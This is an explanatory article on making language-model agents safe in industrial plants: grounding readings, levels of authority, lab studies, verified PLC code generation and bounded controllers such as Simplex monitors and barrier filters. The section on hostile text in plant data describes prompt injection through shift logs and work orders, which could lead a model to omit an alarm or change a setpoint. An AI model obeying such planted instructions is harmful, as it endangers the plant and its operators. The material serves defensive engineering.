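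The remedy is to avoid having the model calculate the number. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru had GPT-4 write a query for a database to run, instead of searching through documents and working out the answer itself. On 139 of the benchmark's tasks, this raised the score from a published 65 percent to between 82 and 83 percent. They also reorganised the data, so the gain does not come from the queries alone. Both work for the company behind the database. The approach helped less with forecasting tasks, because no query can retrieve a value that nobody has measured yet.

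In that design the model still wrote the final answer from the query results and could miscopy them. A stricter system would let the model write only a reference in place of each reading, such as "the current value of TT-4107", and have ordinary software insert the stored number with its unit and time. The software could reject any reading that did not come from such a reference. The model could still choose the wrong tag or an old value, but an operator could trace the number to its source. The system would still report a false value if the sensor itself was wrong.

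This remedy also requires a database that keeps measurements separate from the model's output. In another of Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's designs, the model wrote facts missing from the database into it, labelled as model-derived. They used this for general knowledge, such as the ways an electric motor can fail, where a labelled guess may be useful. Doing the same with sensor readings would be dangerous, because a later program that ignored the label would treat an invented temperature as a measurement.

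A model also needs to be able to leave a question unanswered. *Application of Large Language Models in the Protection of Industrial IoT Systems* (2026) used a model to sort reports of industrial security incidents. The prompt contained only the information in each report and allowed "insufficient evidence" as an answer. The rate of unsupported statements stayed low, but the researchers had written the reports themselves, and real ones are likely to be messier.

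### Hostile text in plant data

Someone may also falsify sensor readings to mislead the model. The same study lists manipulation of process data among the threats to industrial systems. An attacker who alters a reading can choose a value that looks normal. Cross-checks still help, provided the attacker cannot also alter the second source.

Language models have a weakness that PLCs do not. A PLC reads a temperature as a number, which cannot change its program. A language model receives its instructions and the plant's data together as text, and it cannot reliably tell one from the other. If someone writes an instruction to the model in a shift log, work order or supplier's document, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The attacker does not need access to a controller, only to text that the model will read. Sensor descriptions, the metadata that prevents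 misreading, are also text and so need protection from tampering.

Plants can restrict who may edit these records, label where each piece of text came from and filter out suspicious passages. Developers can train models to ignore instructions that appear in data. These measures lower the risk, but none catches everything, so the possible harm depends on what the model is allowed to do after reading the text. If it can only write summaries, a hostile log entry might make it leave out an alarm, which the operator can still find in the original list. If it can also write setpoints, the same entry might make it change a tank's temperature.

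## When a suggestion becomes a command

Plants differ widely in what they put between a model's output and the equipment. The possible arrangements form a ladder of authority with five rungs:

| Rung | What happens to the model's output | In the tank example |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | It describes the plant and proposes nothing | "The tank has been at 80 °C for two hours" |
| Advise | It recommends an action, which a person carries out with the ordinary controls | The model suggests 78 °C and the operator types it in |
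| Draft for approval | It is a complete command, which software executes once a person approves it | The screen shows "setpoint 80 → 78" and an approval button |
| Write within limits | Software executes it without asking anyone, provided it passes a fixed check (a gate) | Any setpoint from 75 to 82 °C takes effect |
| Write freely | Software executes it as it stands | Any setpoint takes effect |

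The level of authority should be defined for each action rather than for a whole product. The same agent may read every sensor, draft setpoints for approval and write freely to the maintenance calendar. Schneider's agents recommend or initiate corrective actions, so their level could be anywhere from "advise" to "write freely".

A model with less authority can be more dangerous. A model that only advises operators when to open a pressurised reactor has less authority than one that can change a tank's temperature setpoint by half a degree on its own, but bad advice about the reactor could do far more harm.

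### Why the label does not settle the rung

In Automation World's *Designing Workflows that Link the PLC, Unified Namespaces and AI* (2025), Dan Malyszko of the engineering firm Malisko describes a typical cautious design in which AI monitors the plant's data and suggests actions, and operators validate each suggestion before it reaches the PLC. The model's formal role is only to advise or draft, but its actual authority depends on what the operators do with its suggestions.

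Suppose a model suggests 1,000 setpoint changes in a year and 50 of them are wrong. If the operators accept everything, 50 wrong changes reach the tank, as many as if the model had written them itself. If they catch 40, only 10 get through:

wrong actions carried out = wrong suggestions × share that people fail to catch

If 40 of 1,000 suggestions were wrong, operators who caught all 40 would still accept the other 960. A high acceptance rate therefore doesn't prove that operators have stopped checking. A plant can test whether they still check by giving them suggestions it knows to be wrong in a training simulator and counting how many they reject, though the result may not hold if the real workload is heavier.

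Even a person who never questions the model may notice an error while carrying out its suggestion, and that chance is lost when the model writes directly to the control system. A technician sent to repair the wrong pump, for example, may notice on arrival that it is running normally. An operator who confirms a number on a screen has fewer chances to notice an error.

### Four decisions on the factory floor

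Entries in a manufacturing execution system (MES) start physical work. But much of what an MES does looks clerical, so a vendor can plausibly describe an agent that works in one as a planning aid.

A scheduling agent at a food plant might reorder the day's production to save an hour and put a nut-free biscuit directly after one with hazelnuts. If the manufacturing execution system dispatches the new schedule automatically, the line may run without the cleaning that the old order allowed for. The agent can reasonably write schedules by itself if fixed software rejects any sequence that breaks a cleaning rule or leaves material waiting too long. Without such software, a planner should approve each change.

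Downloading a recipe means loading a product's steps and target values into the controllers. If an agent picks the 80 °C recipe for a batch that needs 72 °C, a range check will not catch the error, because 80 °C is a normal value for another product. A better check compares the recipe's identity with the order and with the label on the material. Whether the agent can edit recipes or only choose among approved ones also matters.

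A maintenance order works as a command if the technician has no reason to doubt it. A technician told to replace the seal on pump 12 will stop the pump and open it. If the leak is in pump 21, the plant loses the use of a healthy pump and the leak continues. The technician can guard against this by confirming at the machine which pump is leaking and that it is safely isolated. This check doesn't help when an agent fails to issue an order or closes one too early, because no technician goes to the machine.

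Releasing a batch may change only one database field, from "quarantined" to "released", after which warehouse software can ship the goods. An agent can collect the test results and list every deviation, but a person should decide whether to release the batch. For medicines in the European Union, a qualified person must certify each batch. A plant could still let the agent hold a suspicious batch on its own, since a mistaken hold usually wastes time and money, while a batch released by mistake can reach patients. Engineers can't let an agent stop every machine on its own in the same way, because stopping a cooling pump may be more dangerous than leaving it running.

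### Agents that run a laboratory plant

Xia's doctoral dissertation at the University of Stuttgart, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), describes agents that issue commands to a modular production plant in a laboratory. The "digital twin" here is a software layer that mirrors the plant's state, makes its functions available, and carries commands to the machines without first testing them in simulation.

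The design is event-driven. When a signal changes, software adds a timestamped sentence describing the change to a shared log. For example, the sentence might report that a sensor has detected a carrier at the entrance to a conveyor. Each agent receives only the events relevant to its role. A manager agent splits a user's request into tasks, and operator agents each control one module. Operator agents respond to each new event they receive with a short reason and a command. A program called the command handler converts the command into a call to the machine, and the result enters the log as another event.

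The agents choose from a list of functions. They can run a conveyor in a given direction for a given number of seconds, have a robot arm pick a part from a shelf, look up stock, read a part's radio tag or alert a supervisor. The list prevents a model from inventing a new kind of action but not from taking a permitted action at the wrong moment. The limits on the commands agents can send to the plant are therefore rather loose, and people watched the experiments throughout.

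Xia, Jazdi and colleagues (2024), in *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents*, tested the choice of command on 100 cases. To build them, a person operated the plant by hand while software recorded the events. Each case gave the model a prompt with recent events and compared its command with a reference answer. Standard operating procedures in the prompt covered 68 of the cases, and the other 32 involved unexpected events. The researchers then fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on examples of the task:

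| Model | Routine cases, before → after fine-tuning | Unexpected cases, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% → 100% | 41% → 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87% → 94% | 50% → 97% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53% → 99% | 3% → 91% |
| Mistral-7Bx8 | 34% → 61% | 19% → 9% |

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o made all 19 of its errors on unexpected events. In one case, a conveyor failed to move forward. The reference answer was to alert the supervisor, but the model ordered the conveyor to reverse for two seconds to clear a possible jam. Human raters gave its reasoning 3 out of 5 for plausibility. An experienced operator might try the same thing, after checking that nobody had a hand in the machine. The model had permission to reverse the conveyor, and nothing in its list of functions required that check.

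The scores after fine-tuning are much weaker evidence than they look, because Xia and colleagues trained the models on the same 100 cases they used for the test. They wanted to know whether a model could learn a machine's operating knowledge, and argued that such machines mostly repeat the same tasks. That is a fair reason for the experiment, but Xia considers conventional PLC control more efficient and reliable for simple repetitive work. Language models are supposed to help with events that nobody programmed for, and testing that requires cases the model has not seen.

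The models are also old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current ones perform. Xia and colleagues recommended that a model with less than 100 percent accuracy propose actions for a supervisor to approve. That would move the agents down the ladder to "draft for approval".

### An operator interface in plain language

In *Beyond touch-based HMI* (2025), Hofmann, Kreitlein and colleagues replaced the touchscreen on which an operator sets machine values with a text conversation. They connected language models to a Siemens PLC through OPC UA, a standard for exchanging industrial data. The models could use three tools: one read a value, one overwrote it, and one raised or lowered it by a stated amount or percentage. Ordinary code did the arithmetic, so the models only had to choose a tool and supply its inputs.

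The researchers gave five models 50 commands each, involving up to four values: motor speed, temperature and two text fields. A command counted as correct only if every value came out right. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano scored 96 percent, GPT-5 mini 98 percent and two models with published weights 90 percent.

The errors are more worrying than the scores. When told to reduce the motor speed by 10, GPT-5 left out the minus sign and raised it by 10. Sign errors occurred nine times across the models. Qwen3 ran a tool twice and raised the speed by 40 instead of 20. GPT-5 nano misread an instruction to lower the speed by 5 as one to set it to 5. Reading the value back afterwards would confirm only that the PLC had stored the number it was sent, not that the number was right.

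The operator of this system approves the sentence given to the model, not the command that the model makes from it. A vendor could still truthfully say that a person is in control, because an operator starts every action. Hofmann and colleagues describe no check on the size or direction of a change, which puts the model close to "write freely" for those four values. A prompt such as "motor speed 1,500 → 1,510, confirm?" would have exposed the sign error before it reached the motor. In the experiment, GPT-5 mini once asked the user to confirm its interpretation, and the researchers scored that as a failure. That scoring makes sense for measuring whether a command goes through, but a plant that used it to choose a model would be penalising models for asking for confirmation.

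The study did not compare the models with people using a touchscreen, who also make mistakes. Its 50 synthetic commands are too few to estimate how often rare, dangerous errors occur.

### Code that a model writes before the plant runs

In all these examples, the model works at run time, so its output affects the plant as it operates. PLC programs and formal task descriptions belong to design time, so engineers can verify them before the plant uses them. That safeguard disappears if an agent can independently load new code into a running controller, because the download is then a write like any other. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, also distinguishes AI that operates inside a safety-related system from AI that helps to develop one.

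Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM4PLC*, built an early version of the loop that many later systems use:

1. An engineer describes the task in ordinary language, and the model drafts a design and then a program.
2. A syntax checker and a compiler look for code that breaks the rules of the programming language.
3. A model checker, a program called nuXmv, searches the states that a mathematical model of the program can reach and tests whether any of them violates a stated property.
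4. If a check fails, software returns the error to the language model, which revises the code. An engineer can also step in.

For example, a rule may require the tank's steam valve to be closed above 90 °C. The language model's first program closes the valve at 90 °C, but a later line opens it again if the operator has selected manual mode. The program compiles without errors, but the model checker finds the violation and returns a counterexample in which manual mode is on, the temperature is 91 °C and the valve is open. The language model can then move the temperature rule to the end of the program, where no later line can override it.

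With this pipeline, the rate of successful code generation rose from 47 to 72 percent, and experts' rating of the code rose from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10. Accuracy also depends on the task. In *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, Fares (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B edited the arguments in a robot's movement routines with over 99 percent accuracy, but reversed whole routines with 77 to 84 percent accuracy.

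### What the newest tests find

Control code that compiles can still behave incorrectly. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran generated programs beside reference programs and compared their outputs after every PLC cycle. Across eight models and four ways of generating code, 84 percent of the attempts compiled, but only 72 percent behaved correctly in every cycle. One task required shifting four stored bits by one place, but GPT-4o's program copied the new value into all four at once. Its outputs were wrong for two cycles, but a later reset hid the mistake and the final outputs were correct. A slow valve might not respond to such a brief error, but a counter or a latch could. In a sample of 157 faulty programs, checking only the final outputs would have missed 98.

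A valid test result can also become out of date when someone edits the program. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that discards all earlier results after any change to the code. The system allows two repair attempts per check and reports the task as incomplete if the code still fails. Averaged over seven models, 72.6 percent of its programs passed a separate verification, compared with 63.9 percent for the best competing method. However, a program could pass by satisfying only 80 percent of the properties. Such a pass does not show that the program is safe, because the properties it failed could include the rule that closes the steam valve.

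SemaPLC is already part of a programming product from the robot maker KUKA, and some KUKA staff helped develop it. Development time reportedly fell by 45 percent in internal projects. This substantially benefits engineers who still verify the result, but it does not measure how safe the delivered code is.

A program can also issue the right commands in the right order and still fail on a real machine. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises a lift. If the gripper takes slightly longer than usual, the lift rises without the workpiece. To catch such failures, Kim, Lee and colleagues connected generated programs to simulated plants that responded to each output.

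GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84 percent of the easy cases but only 25 percent of the hard ones, in which independent jobs shared equipment. Of the hard motion-control cases that ran, 65 percent broke a safety constraint. The researchers then added four generate-and-verify workflows, including adapted versions of LLM4PLC and SemaPLC, and found no consistent improvement. The adapted workflows had limited budgets, nobody has compared the simulated plants with physical ones, and newer models may do better. But the result is consistent with the limits of the checks. A compiler has no information about how long a gripper takes to close, and a model checker has it only if someone includes it in the model.

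### From a sentence to a proved controller

In *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (Bayat, Abate et al., 2025), researchers at UCLouvain in Belgium and their colleagues used the language model only to describe the problem in a formal language. Conventional software then computed the controller. They tested this on reach-avoid problems, in which a simulated vehicle must reach a target without touching any obstacle.

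Their software, Dionysos, divides the vehicle's possible positions and directions into small cells. For each cell and control input, it works out every cell the vehicle could enter next. It then finds the cells from which some choice of inputs is certain to reach the target and avoid the obstacles. If the calculation covers everything the real system can do, the resulting controller is correct for the problem as stated.

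The researchers wrote 20 problems and phrased each in three ways. They counted a problem as solved if at least one phrasing gave a correct result:

| Method | Problems solved, of 20 | Phrasings solved, of 60 | Problems solved in all three phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o plans the route directly | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o writes the formal description, Dionysos computes the controller | 14 | 34 | 9 |
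| The same, with a second GPT-4o agent checking the description | 16 | 39 | 10 |

Most of the improvement from 20 to 80 percent came from handing the calculation to Dionysos, which accounted for the rise from 20 to 70 percent. The automated checker added the last 10 points and also blocked most of the remaining wrong descriptions, so those could not steer anything. But the checker is a language model and can make mistakes. In longer loops, the agent that wrote the descriptions sometimes produced wrong ones that looked valid enough to pass, so the researchers limited the exchange to two rounds. They acknowledge that the process has no formal guarantee.

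All the errors concerned meaning, not syntax. Suppose the instruction describes an obstacle 4 metres wide and 2 metres high, centred at (10, 5). The obstacle covers 8 to 12 horizontally and 4 to 6 vertically. If the model treats (10, 5) as the lower left corner, the formal obstacle covers 10 to 14 and 5 to 7. Dionysos can then compute a controller that provably avoids the wrong rectangle but drives through part of the real one.

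A follow-up, *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026), tested how well models translate sentences into temporal logic, a notation for rules with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Translation was the weak point. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, translated 69 percent of abstract sentences correctly, but only 48 percent of instructions for a robot in a specific setting. Accuracy fell as the rules became more complex. When the translation was correct and the software could handle it, the software found a controller 97 percent of the time, and all of those controllers satisfied their rules.

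### When the specification is wrong

A proof can show that a program satisfies its specification, but not that the specification describes what the plant needs. At the Yakima gravel plant, a proof that each motor ran whenever its switch was on would probably have succeeded. The missing rule was that a motor must not restart by itself when power returns.

A mistaken rule can also pass because it never applies. If someone types 900 °C instead of 90 °C in the rule for the steam valve, and the sensor can't read above 200 °C, the model checker will correctly confirm that the valve is closed whenever the reading exceeds 900 °C, but this doesn't ensure that the valve closes above 90 °C.

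The risk grows when the same model writes both the program and its specification, because one misunderstanding can enter both. Kim and colleagues found such a case in a transfer task, where the program and the properties both required the receiving station to confirm that it had the workpiece before the machine let go. The station could confirm this only after the release, so the program waited forever, yet it passed every check the model had generated. If an engineer had independently written the properties from the plant's documentation, someone would have been more likely to notice the contradiction.

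Independent authors can still write faulty specifications, so plants need ways to test the specification as well as the program. PLC engineers audited the 117 benchmark tasks that Tu and colleagues used and found defects in the answer keys of 43. In the UCLouvain follow-up, fixed rules turn each formula back into English, and the user must confirm the English version before the software computes a controller. This can expose a mistranslation if the sentence is simple enough to follow and the user reads it carefully.

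Engineers can also test a specification by breaking a program on purpose. Kim and colleagues wrote 542 faulty programs, each meant to trigger a particular rule in their benchmark, and confirmed that every one did. For the tank, an engineer could delete the line that closes the steam valve and run the checks again. If the program still passes, the specification is missing a rule. This method finds only the gaps exposed by faults someone thought to introduce.

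## How a bounded controller works

When a model works at run time, a bounded controller puts fixed logic between the model and the equipment, so that no model output can make the plant do more than the logic permits. *S3A* (2012), a paper on keeping machinery safe when malware has infected its controller, describes the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity".

If a gate admits a command only when the plant will still be in a safe condition afterwards, and the model has no other route to the equipment, the plant stays safe whatever the model proposes, even if the output is random or written by an attacker. To ensure safety, engineers have to verify only the gate, which may be a page of code. An unreliable model will still waste steam and spoil batches.

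The plant still needs its safety instrumented system. Suppose an overfill cut-out fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If it is needed once in ten years, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. If a model without a gate drives the plant to the cut-out once a year, the tank overflows about once in 100 years, even though the safety system is unchanged.

Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes three patterns for building a safer system around an AI component. In the back-up pattern, a monitor detects trouble and switches to a simpler non-AI function, which may just cut the power. In the supervision pattern, constraints restrict the AI to a safe subset of actions. In the redundancy pattern, several AI components vote. Engineers may use one pattern or combine them. The Bureau of Indian Standards published the same text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and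 AI Systems* (2024).

Voting works poorly for language models because models that learned from much the same text and receive the same readings do not fail independently. If they did, and each of three models were wrong 5 percent of the time, two or more would be wrong together in only 0.7 percent of cases. In RISE's kiln test, none of the models identified the drifting moisture sensor, so a vote among them would not have helped. In *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a set of slides on a draft of the technical report, Egawa and Mariani (2022) reserve redundancy for cases where engineers have neither a back-up nor known limits.

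A second model that reviews the first one's proposals has the same weakness. *OperAItor* tested this in a simulated chemical plant with 20 fault scenarios. With a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, the plant stopped in 13 scenarios when nothing checked the proposals, in 15 when the same model acted as judge, and in 7 when fixed rules did the checking. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so the difference between 13 and 15 may be due to chance, but the judge did not reduce the number of stoppages.

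### Fixed limits and rate limits

A storage tank with straight sides has a cross-section of 2 m². The level is 3.0 m and must not exceed 3.6 m, and 0.02 m³ of liquid flows out every second. A language model sets the inflow once a minute, and it proposes 0.05 m³/s:

new level = 3.0 + (0.05 − 0.02) × 60 ÷ 2 = 3.9 m

The simplest gate clips every command to a fixed range. With a maximum of 0.03 m³/s, the level would rise by only 0.3 m in that minute. But the model can keep commanding 0.03 m³/s, which would bring the level to 3.6 m after two minutes and 3.9 m after three. The gate limits the inflow but not the level, which determines the hazard. With a steady outflow, a fixed limit protects this tank indefinitely only if it is no higher than 0.02 m³/s, which also prevents the level from ever rising.

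A rate limit restricts how far a command may move in one step. If the inflow starts at 0.02 m³/s and may rise by only 0.005 m³/s each minute, a single absurd proposal has little effect. If the model keeps proposing higher inflows, the level still passes 3.6 m in the third minute, but the delay gives an operator time to notice.

Both kinds of limit belong to the supervision pattern. The technical report warns that simple limits "overly inhibit" an AI component until it behaves like the limiter itself, and that they are generally unsuitable for equipment that responds gradually. *OperAItor* gives its agents a fixed range for each setpoint, such as 325 to 340 kelvin for the reactor, but states that staying within the ranges does not guarantee a safe outcome. Such limits are still useful because they need no plant model and an engineer can check them in minutes. They are sufficient on their own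 only if every permitted value is safe in every state the plant can reach.

### Priority selectors

Plants often have to trade one limit against another. Selectors do this with very little logic, by passing on the largest or smallest of several numbers. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, explains them with a cow barn that has one fan. The fan normally runs at 50 percent. It must run faster if carbon dioxide exceeds 1,000 parts per million or the temperature exceeds 20 °C, and slower if the temperature drops below 5 °C. Three controllers each calculate the speed that their own limit requires, and selectors combine the results:

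fan speed = max(CO₂ demand, min(cold demand, max(heat demand, 50%)))

On a freezing day, the cold controller might output 20 percent and the CO₂ controller 35. The inner part of the formula then gives 20, and the outermost selector raises it to 35. The barn gets colder than 5 °C, but the air stays acceptable. The CO₂ controller takes priority because its selector comes last, closest to the fan, and a person chose that order in advance. In a harsher version of the example, Skogestad lets the air get worse to keep the barn from freezing, until CO₂ reaches 3,000 parts per million. Beyond that the cows would fall ill, so air quality takes priority again.

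*A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory* (Nogueira and Skogestad, 2026) puts language models into this structure. Each control loop has its own agent, whose prompt covers only that loop's variable, setpoint and priority. A fixed chain of rules resolves every conflict between the agents, regardless of their outputs. The test case was again barn ventilation, over a four-day scenario with mixed seasons. A small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, ran offline on a consumer graphics card. It acted every five minutes and explained each decision in text that could go into a logbook.

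The guarantee is limited because a selector chooses between demands without checking whether they are right. If the agent for the cold limit wrongly asks for 0 percent on that freezing day, the fan still runs at 35 percent. But if the agent for carbon dioxide wrongly asks for 0, the fan drops to 20 percent and the air goes bad, even though the selectors are working as designed. A plant can avoid this problem by leaving the most important loop to an ordinary PID controller. Nogueira and Skogestad also tested a version in which a Claude model did the coordinating. A plant that handed arbitration to a model would lose the safety guarantee, because only fixed rules can provide it.

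Selectors come closest to the supervision pattern, though clause 10.2 does not mention them. Skogestad notes that noisy measurements can make them switch rapidly back and forth, and that the theory of their stability is unfinished.

### A backup that takes over

In the Simplex architecture, an untrusted controller runs the plant as long as a simple backup could still return the plant to a safe state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists the parts: an unverified primary controller, a backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a preset roll-and-pull manoeuvre. This is the backup pattern of clause 10.2.

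The monitor has to switch to the backup well before the limit, because the plant keeps moving while the backup takes effect. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the backup can keep the plant safe from that state onward. For the storage tank, the backup might close the inlet valve, which takes 20 seconds to act. At an inflow of 0.05 m³/s the level rises by 1.5 cm a second, or 30 cm in 20 seconds, so 3.3 m is the highest level from which the backup can still keep the tank within its limit.

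The time between the monitor's checks reduces the margin further. A monitor that checks the level every second has to switch at 3.285 m. If it checks only once a minute, the level can rise by 90 cm between checks, so it has to switch at 2.4 m. With the tank already at 3.0 m, the model would then have no control. Checking more often therefore lets the model stay in control at higher levels, without any change to the model.

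*S3A* describes one version in which the monitor and the backup run on a separate chip from the complex controller. If malware takes over the complex controller, the monitor can still switch control to the backup. The same arrangement would protect a plant from a model that has followed a hostile instruction in a shift log.

Proving in advance that a backup always works can be difficult. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes an alternative in which software repeatedly predicts the path the backup would take from the system's present state. If the newest path is unsafe, the system follows the most recent safe one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that run-time checks can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevented collisions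 in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

Choosing a backup takes knowledge of the particular process. *OperAItor*'s reactor needs heat for its reaction, and the incoming feed absorbs some of that heat. When the pressure first gets too high, the protective logic stops the heating and opens the vents but leaves the feed running. Shutting off the feed too would remove a source of cooling.

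### Filters that preserve a margin

Simplex takes control away from the model completely. A safety filter makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the plant safe. Many filters rely on a control barrier function, written h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the tank, h can be the remaining margin, 3.6 m minus the level, which starts at 0.6 m. At every step the filter requires:

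h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now), where 0 < γ ≤ 1

The number γ is the share of the margin that one step may use. According to *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a system that starts inside the safe region and meets this condition at every step never leaves it. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves this by showing that after k steps, h is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value, so it cannot be negative.

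With γ = 0.5, each step may use at most half the remaining margin. The level may therefore rise by 0.3 m in the first minute, which takes 0.6 m³ of liquid, or 0.01 m³/s more than flows out. The filter cuts the model's proposal from 0.05 to 0.03 m³/s. If the model keeps asking for 0.05, the next minutes look like this:

| Minute | Measured level at start | Permitted inflow | Measured level at end | Real level at end if the sensor reads 0.5 m low |
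|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 m | 0.0300 m³/s | 3.30 m | 3.80 m |
| 2 | 3.30 m | 0.0250 m³/s | 3.45 m | 3.95 m |
| 3 | 3.45 m | 0.0225 m³/s | 3.525 m | 4.025 m |

The measured level approaches 3.6 m without reaching it. A γ of 1 would allow 0.04 m³/s and bring the tank exactly to its limit in one minute. A γ of 0.1 would allow only 0.022 m³/s but leave more time to deal with a surprise.

A formula for h counts as a barrier function only if every safe state has at least one permitted command. Suppose the inlet valve leaks and can't hold the flow below 0.025 m³/s. The level then rises by at least 15 cm a minute, but at 3.5 m the rule permits only 5 cm, so no command satisfies it. Engineers need to find such states during design, because the filter will have no permitted command to send if the tank reaches one in operation.

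The technical report classes barrier functions under the supervision pattern and recommends them over simple limits for equipment that responds gradually. It notes that they tend to be conservative and do not actively steer the plant back towards safer conditions. It suggests combining a filter with a backup by having the barrier function trigger a switch to a conventional controller, where one is available.

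Larger plants make the arithmetic harder. For the tank, the filter needs one subtraction and one division. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) explains that the step-by-step version generally requires solving a nonconvex optimisation problem, and software may be slow to solve it or settle on a poor answer. Such a filter takes more than a page of code, and engineers have to verify the solver too. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) points out that the usual filter makes the smallest correction now without accounting for the corrections this will force later. For example, it may let the tank get close to its limit and then have to correct it every minute.

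Control engineers have a related tool, called a reference governor, that can be used with a model that proposes setpoints. *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (2022) adds one to the controls of a nuclear reactor design. The governor checks whether a requested setpoint change would violate a constraint at any time step, and it leaves the underlying controllers unchanged.

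### Trying each proposal in a simulation

Deriving a barrier function for every hazard in a chemical plant is a great deal of work. If the plant has a digital twin, software can simply run each proposal forward and see what happens. The gate that Rosenthal built for a simulated distillation column does the following:

1. When the model proposes new purity targets, the gate copies the column's current state.
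2. It simulates the copy 30 minutes ahead under those targets, with the ordinary controllers running.
3. It compares the result with nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and actuators.
4. If the simulated column breaks a limit, the gate blocks the proposal, keeps the last accepted targets and records how far each value was from its limit.

A crashed simulation also counts as a block. The gate contains no learned component, so an investigator can rerun any decision and get the same answer.

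The check covers only the simulated period. Suppose the storage tank had a gate that simulated three minutes ahead, and the model proposed 0.025 m³/s. The simulated level ends at 3.45 m, so the proposal passes. Two minutes later the real level is 3.3 m, the simulated level ends at 3.75 m, and the gate blocks the model. If the gate then falls back on the last accepted command, it applies 0.025 m³/s again and the tank overflows anyway. The fallback has to be safe from the present state, which earlier approval does not guarantee.

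Rosenthal's column had a milder form of this problem. The model moved its targets a little at a time, and the gate accepted each proposal because it was harmless by itself. A gate that checks proposals one at a time can't detect this cumulative drift. By the time the gate intervened, the last accepted targets had drifted too, so it limited the damage but didn't restore the product.

*OperAItor* handles the fallback differently. Its twin also simulates 30 minutes, but it compares each proposal with doing nothing. If no proposal restores normal operation, the best remaining one may go ahead, provided it is better than doing nothing. This makes sense during a fault, when keeping the old settings can be the most dangerous choice.

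Its twin has two advantages that a real one would not: it is an exact copy of the simulated plant, and the plant's clock stops while the agents decide. *From Detection to Action* (2026) likewise reports that simulation caught infeasible actions before agents carried them out. For industrial use, it proposes adding a deterministic fallback, access control and a separation between office and plant networks. In clause 10.2's terms, a twin supervises when it blocks a command, and it needs a back-up to handle what comes next.

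### Checking a proposal against the plant's drawings

Besides getting levels or flows wrong, a proposal may name a valve that does not exist or include a command to open a thermometer. A piping and instrumentation diagram shows every vessel, pipe, valve and instrument in a plant and how they connect. Software can store the diagram as a network and search it.

*Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) confines the language model to a layer that only observes the plant and proposes actions. Fixed software verifies the proposals and executes them. It uses the plant diagram to check whether the named item exists, whether anything can move it, whether the action fits the position the item takes when it fails, and what the action would affect downstream. Each scenario also has a separate list of forbidden actions.

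Schall tested the checks on 43 purpose-made proposals, and they caught every error in the categories they covered. In another 50 runs across five simulated processes, language models proposed unsafe actions in 10 to 70 percent of runs, depending on the scenario. The checks again caught every invalid proposal in the covered categories.

The result shows that the software finds the mistakes it was written to find, not that it would catch hazards missing from the list. The sample is also small. Even if all 43 proposals had been faulty and typical of real errors, zero misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 7 percent. An inflow of 0.05 m³/s into the storage tank could pass the check on the valve because the valve exists and can move, but the drawing doesn't show how full the tank is.

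*OperAItor* extends this kind of check from equipment to documentation. Before a command goes through, fixed rules require a record of the evidence for it, the hazard it addresses, the agent's authority and the relevant steps of the operating procedure. The evidence must come from a log of measurements and alarms, so the model can't use its own mistaken diagnosis as proof. An action that passes these rules can still be harmful, because the model may cite true measurements in support of a bad idea. A further optional check simulates the action's consequences.

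Checks like these are supervision in the sense of clause 10.2. They cover kinds of error that a barrier function does not, but they give much weaker guarantees about the plant's behavior, so they work best when followed by another gate.

### What has to be true for the bound to hold

Each of these guarantees depends on conditions, and a plant can lose one without anybody noticing.

The gate needs a valid model of the plant. The tank's filter assumes that 0.02 m³/s flows out. If the outlet clogs just after the filter has approved an inflow of 0.03 m³/s, the level rises by 0.9 m in the minute and reaches 3.9 m, which the filter was supposed to prevent. Engineers can allow for this by planning for the lowest outflow they consider possible. If that is zero, the filter permits an inflow of only 0.01 m³/s. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026)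 describes robust filters of this kind, which adjust the barrier condition to cover disturbances and model errors up to a stated size. A larger error can still lead the filter to approve an unsafe action.

Measurements need the same scepticism. If the level sensor reads 0.5 m low, the real level is 3.5 m when the filter starts, and the first step it calculates as safe ends at 3.8 m. The table's last column shows the filter continuing to operate normally from there. A better formula would not correct the wrong starting value, so the gate needs an independent measurement. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 0.5 m, the filter can treat a reading of 3.0 m as 3.5 m and permit about 0.022 m³/s. The gate must also take its readings directly from the instruments, never from text that the model receives or writes.

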